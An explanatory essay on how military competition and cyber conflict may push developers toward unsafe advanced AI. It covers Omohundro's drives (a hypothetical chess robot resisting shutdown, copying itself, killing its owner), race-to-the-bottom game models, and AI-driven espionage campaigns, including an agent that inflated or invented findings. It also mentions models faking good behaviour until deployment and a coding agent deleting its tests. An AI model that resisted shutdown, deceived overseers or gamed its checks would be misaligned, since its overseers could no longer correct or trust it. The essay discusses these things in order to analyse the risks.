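# How Cyberwar, Information Warfare and Military Competition Push Toward Unsafe Advanced AI

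## What the claim says and where it came from

Some researchers argue that military rivalry pushes developers to build and deploy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) faster, and with less care, than they otherwise would. They think the pressure is strongest in cyber conflict, which means spying on, disrupting or damaging an adversary through its computer networks, in peace or in war. A well-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 after it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The word "cyberwar" fits only the most destructive forms of cyber conflict. Information warfare is the use of true or false information to influence an adversary's public, leaders or forces, as when a government plants forged documents in a rival's newspapers before an election. Some military doctrines also include cyber and electronic attacks in information warfare. Drones and reconnaissance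 add to the military demand for AI.

The claim is about advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of today's leading models, including agents that act on their own. One such system might write software, translate an intercepted message and draft a plan of attack. Armed forces already use plenty of narrow AI, which is software for a single task, such as picking out vehicles in drone video. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) complain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars of international relations have looked overwhelmingly at narrow AI. They are concerned with a race between the United States and China to be the first to develop AI that matches or far exceeds human ability. The loser would face a dominant rival, and the race could start a war. It could also weaken safety practices and regulation until people lost control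 of the AI.

### A chain of four links

The claim is easier to judge in pieces:

1. Rivalry between states creates demand for faster and more autonomous systems, that is, systems that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one.
2. That demand reaches the companies and laboratories that develop AI.
3. Haste lowers the safety of what they build and field.
4. Less safe systems raise the chance of a catastrophe, such as a war nobody intended or AI that nobody can stop.

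Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Someone who gave each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 24%. These figures are only illustrative, and each link can hold to a different degree (haste might lower safety a little or a lot), but a chain of plausible steps can still be less likely than not. Even if the chain fails, AI could still be unsafe, because companies can rush development for profit without any military pressure.

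The security dilemma is the reason to expect rivalry to create demand. When one state takes steps for its own safety, it makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and both sides suffered more without gaining a great military advantage. He applies the same logic to speed. If one side gains time by automating its decisions, the other has to automate too, even if the machines decide badly.

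An arms race is a narrower idea. In ordinary use it means rivals building up or improving weapons in response to one another, as Britain and Germany did with warships before 1914. Scharre uses a stricter test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires military spending on both sides to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5%. Military AI fell far short of that test. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. That figure is old, and it bears more on whether the competition counts as an arms race than on whether it makes AI less safe. Scharre thinks that competition short of an arms race could still lead states to cut corners on testing.

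His point about private money is a stronger objection, but to a different step in the argument. Most investment in AI came from the private sector, and most of that did not go into weapons. If companies would move just as fast without military customers, then military demand reaches developers but has little effect. The same would be true if armed forces mainly bought narrow AI.

Whether haste lowers safety depends partly on what "safety" covers. It includes both ordinary reliability and alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. If a programmer tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, the agent is capable but poorly aligned. Scharre notes that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, often more robust than the commercial version, and those reasons could persist under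 pressure. But Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, or Department of War in its own documents of 2026), wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as Lawfare reported. His statement shows a willingness to accept less safety, but it is not evidence that any system has become less safe. Game theorists have modelled why rivals might trade safety for speed.

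The last link often involves loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. An example would be an agent that had copied itself onto servers its operators couldn't reach. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar, requiring only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model."

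Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that conflict could make it more likely because people at war may field systems that are hard to control, give them risky powers, and do so where faults are hard to notice and fix. The paper calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses because there is little direct historical or empirical evidence on the question.

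### Omohundro's argument

An early version of the claim came from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who founded the think tank Self-Aware Systems. His 2014 paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, published in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that military and economic pressure was speeding up the development of autonomous systems, and that such systems would tend to behave harmfully unless people designed them very carefully.

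Omohundro set out the first half in excerpts from the preprint, which he posted online the year before. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) concludes the series. Most machines of the time followed pre-programmed rules and left novel decisions to a person, which limited those decisions to human speed. This is a handicap against a faster rival, so whoever takes the person out of the loop gains an edge. High-frequency traders had already done this. Omohundro thought the pressure was strongest in military conflict, and he named missile defence, cyber warfare and drones. Autonomous systems are also cheap to copy, while systems that need a lot of human attention are not, so the advantage grows with numbers.

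Omohundro drew part of his evidence from the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), in which the service's chief scientist set research priorities for the next two decades. He cited its forecast that by 2030 humans would be the weakest component in a wide array of systems. In slides for a talk in late 2014, he also quoted its passage on how decision speed would give an operational advantage over "adversaries who are limited to human planning and decision speeds."

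The report also warns that nobody knew how to verify highly autonomous systems. Such a system might meet so many different situations that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the Air Force could not certify anything beyond fairly low levels of autonomy. An adversary might gain an advantage by fielding these systems without certification. This is close to the modern worry about unsafe competition. But the chief scientist proposed developing better verification methods, which he thought might take a decade or more, rather than dropping the requirement. The report therefore supports the claim that rivalry creates demand for autonomous systems, but it is also some evidence against the claim that haste must follow.

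The second half of Omohundro's case goes back to an earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). That half starts with someone designing a weapon, such as the Israeli missile defence system Iron Dome. Each interception used two missiles at $50,000 apiece, often against a rocket that cost a few hundred dollars and might land in an empty field. The control software has to weigh the expected harm from the rocket against the expected cost of stopping it. Economists have shown that making such trade-offs consistently is equivalent to assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and choosing the action that gives the highest utility on average. With lives at stake, designers will want consistency, so they will build something close to a maximiser of expected utility.

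Omohundro wrote the ideal out formally. At each step t the system receives a sensory input Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. It has a utility function U over whole sequences of inputs, and a probability P for each sequence given the actions taken. The rational action is

Aₜ = argmax Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) · P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ)

where the sum runs over every possible future input, and the system picks later actions by the same rule. No real machine can do this in full. The number of computations grows as n·Sⁿ·Aⁿ, where S and A now stand for the number of possible inputs and actions. With ten of each and twenty steps, that is about 2 × 10⁴¹. Real systems must approximate, and Omohundro argued that sufficiently powerful approximations would still show the behaviour that worried him.

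He illustrated that behaviour with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. If it expects its owner to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the owner, because its utility function covers only chess and doesn't penalise murder. It would also resist being made to play checkers, since that would leave less time for chess. It would have a reason to copy itself in case it was damaged. More computing power and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also try to use its resources more efficiently and improve its own design.

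Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless its design explicitly counteracts them. The argument holds even without a hostile programmer, as long as the system's goal leaves out most of what people care about.

He proposed mathematical proof as a remedy. Engineers would first build limited systems and prove that each one runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably when it should, and limits its own self-improvement. Those systems would then help to design and check more powerful successors. He compared this to the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the arch can support itself. He also saw a disadvantage to safety limits that matters a great deal under competition. A harmful system without them can act more aggressively and use its resources more efficiently, so a safe system needs more resources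 to keep up.

Omohundro (2015) made the link from arms races to hurried deployment most plainly in a later short essay, *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*. He wrote that arms races would bring "tremendous pressure for rapid system development," and that deployment might come sooner than would otherwise be desirable.

### The argument reaches the military

The defence press covered the paper before it appeared in print. In April 2014, Tucker explained the chess robot in *Why There Will Be A Robot Uprising*, an article for *Defense One*, and connected it with the US military's interest in lethal autonomous systems. Eshelman and Derrick (2015) took up the argument in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, and asked what would happen if a goal-driven agent became "an adversary instead of a tool."

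They illustrated Omohundro's drives with incidents an officer could picture. A system seeking efficiency might shut down a power grid that it judged redundant but people depended on. One seeking resources might manipulate financial markets to pay for satellite access. They observed that US Cyber Command, which is responsible for defending military networks, seemed fixated on human hackers and paid no explicit attention to artificial agents. They doubted that one country could hold back AI research alone, given the military and economic incentives to continue. They recommended that the Pentagon set up a working group with industry to survey current efforts on goal-driven agents and report to officials. They also recommended research into building ethics into machines.

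The article's precedents give only weak support for its concern. Eshelman and Derrick list the "I Love You" and Code Red worms, Stuxnet, and Heartbleed, a security flaw found in 2014. These show that simple software can do wide damage without any hostile intent of its own. But none of them acquired resources to serve a goal, and Heartbleed was a programming mistake rather than an agent. Eshelman and Derrick also listed as an assumption, without testing it, that military incentives would continue to drive AI forward.

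### Where today's models differ

Omohundro reasoned about a machine with an explicit utility function, but nobody writes one for a present-day language model. Developers train the model on large amounts of data and, as Rendall and colleagues note, increasingly with the help of other AI systems, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well. The training score is not a goal stored inside the finished model. Researchers have to study the model to find out whether it has stable goals at all, and its choices can shift with the wording of a request. The economists' theorem shows that inconsistent choices leave an agent worse off, but not that training removes them.

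Omohundro knew that the AI systems of his time were not ideal reasoners. In his 2015 essay, he acknowledged that they mostly learned statistical models from data, but he expected the next generation to rewrite and improve its own software. His argument is best read as a forecast of what such systems would become, because a system that redesigns itself has reason to remove its own inconsistencies. This has partly begun, since AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, but helping engineers build the next model is different from redesigning oneself to serve a fixed goal.

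So the chess robot example cannot establish whether a trained model will resist being switched off. That takes experiments, and some current models have shown a growing ability to undermine oversight. Newer arguments for the same danger start from how models are trained. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several, including a 2022 argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably end in loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. One worry in this literature is that a model could behave well during training to win trust, then seize power after deployment. This could happen without anyone writing down a utility function, but only if training produces a model with lasting aims.

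The plan for formal proofs has fared worse. A proof needs a precise statement of what the system must do and a program whose workings a mathematician can follow. Neither exists for a trained network that is required to "do what the commander intends." JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2017 that it was not clear that existing AI was open to any sort of software verification. Scharre quotes the group calling this "a serious issue" for military use. Part of Omohundro's proposal survives because some of his constraints applied to the machinery around the system, whatever its goals. Engineers might still prove that a data centre's control software will cut the power on command, but that proof would not show what the model does before anyone gives the command.

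## Why rivals give up safety for speed

Rivals who all fear a disaster can still make one likely, because each gains by being slightly less careful than the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. These teams could be companies or states.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

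There are n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that slightly reducing safety rarely changes the winner. When μ is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on who takes the fewest precautions.

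Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team then faces the same choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a safety level that no team wants to abandon while the others keep to it. To find it, imagine that one team cuts its safety from s to s − ε, where ε is tiny:

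- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival, rather than losing to one, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. So the team gains εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. So it loses ε/n.

At the equilibrium these are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne), or s = 1 if μ/(ne) is more than 1.

In the paper's model, the chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the level of safety the teams choose. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the enmity between two teams is halved to e = 0.5, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

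Two hostile teams end up at 50% safety because each can gain by cutting its own. If both were completely safe, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But one team could cut its safety to about 0.82, win two races in three, and raise its expected payoff to 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where each expects only 0.25. A team that returned to complete safety alone would win one race in eight and expect 0.125, so neither does, even though both would expect twice as much as they do now if they returned together.

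### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they rarely win, and so rarely suffer the consequences. If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would do better to choose less and win.

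These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. For example, with two hostile teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both. Adding teams also usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field is less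 likely to produce a weak, reckless winner.

A newer model gives a similar result for the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

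### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even a terrible risk would not make a rational actor stop. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, uses real options theory, a branch of finance that treats an irreversible investment as an option to act now or later. Uncertainty normally makes it valuable to wait, but Tan argues that waiting loses this value when a rival's mistake would ruin both sides.

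Two players can deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. The AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π. Deployment costs I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. The player who comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting one line from the other cancels it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. A player therefore prefers to be first whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

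In a made-up example, the loser gets nothing (S = 0), the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200. Being first is better than being second once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only once V passes 62.5. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". At V = 40, a player expects to lose 18 by deploying and 40 by letting the rival deploy, so it deploys. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If D doubles to 400, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 112.5.

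Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so it has more reason to hold back the more destructive a war would be. In Tan's account, a state that holds back in the AGI race is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival.

Differences in trust make things worse. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Its reason to go first grows by D × (0.8 − 0.7), which is 20 in the example. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would want to be first even if AGI had no economic value at all. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it is largest for the people most afraid of a catastrophe. (The formula also works in reverse. A player who thought its rival was the more careful one would have a reason to let it go first.)

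### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Tan compares being first with being second. What if neither side deploys? Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to both, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With V = 40, one side's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 0 | −40 |
| **It deploys** | −18 | −29 |

Each side now does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together. A hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry, so one who doubts his partner will chase a rabbit instead. The game has two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where neither does, and both hunters prefer the first. In the table, deploying is the better choice only if the rival is more than 62% likely to deploy.

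If the prize rises to V = 100, a side that deploys alone expects to gain 30, and each side does better by deploying whether or not its rival does. But if both deploy, each expects to lose 5, whereas each would get 0 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both sides to deploy. Trust cannot help, because each side would deploy even if it were certain that the other would wait.

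So the whole suicide region is a stag hunt once neither side is forced to deploy. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. But if it convinced both sides that D was 500 rather than 200, deploying alone at V = 100 would go from a gain of 30 to a loss of 30, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. The two sides would still need to trust each other, but an agreement could hold.

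Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates when the race becomes a stag hunt. If losing control of the AI is d times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + d). That threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

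The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI because building it and "firing" it are the same act. Ash concluded that states could hold back only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. By the formula, that is roughly right for someone who thinks doom is only as bad as winning is good. One commenter pointed out that some people might weigh the two equally, since a winner could put its values into effect on a vast scale.

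*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers matters. The paper cuts the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for catastrophic risks, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. It then cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain lasting dominance. A state whose rival holds back now does equally well by racing or holding back. A state racing alone could also lose control of its AI, which would lower that payoff further and make the game a stag hunt, in which each state does best to hold back if the other does.

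### A model in which states choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe means a loss of C. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

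Their formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.59 | C above 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.76 | C above 2.16 |
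| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.81 | C above 5.91 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, where both do best if both pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above the higher threshold, both pause even without trust. Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller or the race is less predictable.

Unequal states can also end up in a fourth situation, which the paper calls "subversion". With W = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 2 and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its best chance to catch up.

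Both models treat catastrophe as a cost to everyone, but the moratorium model favours a pause where Tan's favours a race, because a state that pauses in the moratorium model can still win. In the first row of the table, it beats a racing rival about 18% of the time. If both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence safely, so pausing in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium.

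If a racing state were certain to beat a paused one, the lower threshold would rise from 1.59 to 2.33 and the higher one would disappear. A state facing a determined racer would then race too, however large the catastrophe, as Tan found. The two states would still be in a stag hunt, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the rival might still hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan makes a similar point about their model, saying that it describes the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race already under way, in which the rival speeds up by default. But a state that is speeding up can slow down, at least until somebody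 deploys.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the players do this. Two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The results depend on the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

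- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain lasting restraint.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium, and racing at top speed in all circumstances is not.

A disaster ends both firms' profits, just as it ruins both players in Tan's model. Here, though, a large enough risk does deter racing, because the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. The more careful firm can lose surprisingly little. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5%. The leader still races, because even a small loss is a reason not to slow down first.

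Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information added to the danger, but in their model the players race only once, so knowing that a rival is close behind is a reason to cut corners. When players can keep adjusting, the same knowledge lets each punish the other for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, restraint would be harder to sustain between military programmes than between companies, since armed forces have more reason to hide what they have.

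### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models are too simple because they treat safety only as something that slows a developer down. In a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that developers need some safety just to make their systems effective in the real world. If better performance makes up for half the time a team spends on safety, the model's equilibrium safety level doubles to 2μ/(ne). With μ = 1, two hostile teams become completely safe, and the risk with five falls from 80% to 60%.

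Competition gives developers more reason to fix some faults than others. A coding agent that deletes the tests it should pass is a bad product, so its developer will want to fix it. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power might be an excellent product up to that point, so competition gives its developer little reason to look for the problem. The formulas cannot show how much military safety work addresses each kind of fault, which would take evidence from real weapons programmes.

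Assuming a single winner may exaggerate the pressure to rush. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country might need to be many steps ahead, rather than one, to dominate its rivals, and that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before then. Most military competition is also ongoing, so a state that fields a better hacking tool this year has to do it again next year. The prize in each round is smaller, which favours caution in these models, but states face repeated pressure to compete.

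If only one developer releases an advanced AI, however, there is only one chance of disaster. If five developers each released an AI that was 80% likely to be safe, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 67%, compared with 20% for a single developer. Roussel and colleagues list the omission of this added risk as a limit of their model, which stops as soon as one state succeeds.

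Treating a country as a single player also overlooks competing interests within it. Presidents face elections, and Roussel and colleagues note that competing for office can reward short-term decisions that go against the country's long-term interest. The companies that build the AI have rivals at home, so they could still be under pressure to hurry even if two governments agreed to slow down. Individuals may also see the stakes differently from their countries. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that for one ageing decision-maker, reaching superintelligence quickly could be the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely.

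The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the risk and agrees on it. Suppose both sides think losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, so that they face a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk is below 10%. One side puts the risk at 20% and the other at 2%. The optimistic side will race whatever its rival does. The worried side would pause if its rival did, but if it knows the rival's estimate, it will expect the rival to race and will race too. For a pause to hold, both sides must fear losing control enough, and each must be confident that the other does.

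Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing. They cite public letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes founded since. These show that officials have heard the warning, but not how they would weigh it against falling behind a rival. The head of the Pentagon has ranked moving too slowly as the greater risk.

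## How cyber conflict creates demand for more capable AI

In the race models, rivals give up the most safety when a small advantage decides who wins. Cyber conflict may fit this description better than any other part of military competition. An AI system that is slightly better at reading code can find a flaw that everyone else has missed, and one flaw can be enough to get into a network.

### Why the pull may be strongest here

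Breaking into networks and defending them is digital work. A hacker reads code, types commands and studies the results, and a language model with access to a computer can do all of that. A better drone, by contrast, needs a motor, a battery and a factory. AI companies train their models to write and repair software because programmers will pay for it. Much of that skill carries over to hacking, so armed forces don't have to wait for a military version.

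Speed matters because an intruder only has to finish before somebody notices. An agent that carries out several operations a second can copy a database while an analyst is still reading the first alert. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article from US Army Cyber Command, describes the command's front lines as entirely digital and speed as its "primary weapon". Omohundro's argument about slow human decisions applies here because machines operate far faster than people in this field.

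An AI model that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. If a model discovers that a water company's control software accepts commands without checking who sent them, the company can fix the flaw or an attacker can use it. A state that acquires AI to protect its own networks therefore also gains a way into other people's networks, whatever it intended. This makes the security dilemma worse than it is for purely defensive measures such as concrete bunkers, which can't be used to invade a neighbour.

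Rivals also can't count each other's cyber capabilities. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but not a state's list of software flaws it could exploit. States have good reason to keep these flaws secret, because a target that learns of one will fix it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

Even insiders can disagree about what their own country's AI can do. In June 2026 Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos, a restricted model from the American company Anthropic, had broken into almost all US classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the defence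 editor of *The Economist* then posted that a US official thought Warner had misunderstood. The official described the work as red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. If a senator who receives secret briefings can be mistaken about his own country's abilities, foreign governments, which have less information, can be too, and they may prefer to assume the worst.

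These features explain why a state would want AI for cyber conflict, but not whether it needs the most advanced model available. That depends on how much better the best models are at the work and whether attackers and defenders have been satisfied with less capable ones.

### The campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirmed that the attackers broke into a handful of the targets and stole data.

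Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests it received. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in and which data to take. In one sequence the AI worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The 80 to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the labour and is a poor guide to who was in charge, since the remaining 10 to 20% included nearly every decision that mattered.

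The AI often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This also gives attackers a reason to want a model that makes fewer false claims, since they would need fewer people to check its work.

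Anthropic attributed the campaign without qualification to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but its report gives no technical evidence that an outsider could check. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude on its own service, so its account of that use is easier to trust than its claim about who they were. It also had a commercial interest in the report's closing argument that defenders need models like Claude.

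### The intrusion in Taiwan

The next well-documented case came in July 2026, when the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had worked together to break into the systems of an unnamed Asian government. A source told the *Financial Times* that the victim was Taiwan. The day after Dream published its account, the Taiwanese government confirmed an AI-driven campaign against it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

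Dream found that in roughly four days the attackers mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, some of them from the justice ministry. They also scanned the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the American security company Tenable, dates the intrusion to 1–4 July. If those dates are right, the attackers had finished more than two weeks before Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July.

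Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mix of manual hacking and help from AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days*. Many of the security professionals SC Media consulted also did not call the attack fully autonomous. No one has published an estimate comparable to Anthropic's 80 to 90%.

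The public attribution is much weaker than in the earlier case. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, the ministry said it had determined the source of the attacks but did not disclose it. The ministry's statement did not mention China. Tenable calls the operator "suspected China-linked", and many observers share that suspicion because of the history between the two governments, but Taiwan has not confirmed it.

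Both campaigns were espionage with no reported damage to the systems themselves, so neither was cyberwar in the narrow sense. They show that attackers will hand over most of an operation to AI when they can, but they are weaker evidence of demand for the most advanced AI. In 2025 the attackers used a leading commercial model, but mostly with ordinary, freely available hacking tools. In the Taiwan campaign, attackers allegedly used open-source agents, which anyone can download. These agents are software built around a language model, and we can't infer how capable the model was from the fact that the agent was open-source.

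### What a better model is worth

The best evidence that stronger models make a difference comes from controlled tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete without help, usually defined as the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend.

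Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found a similar result in a test involving ten professional security experts. It estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models in the study completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours.

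If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows about 2.8 times in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold. American experts estimated in August 2026 that China was perhaps six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models. At the faster rate, models six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. A government that let its access to new models lapse for half a year would lose an advantage of that size and would have to catch up with the best models to regain it.

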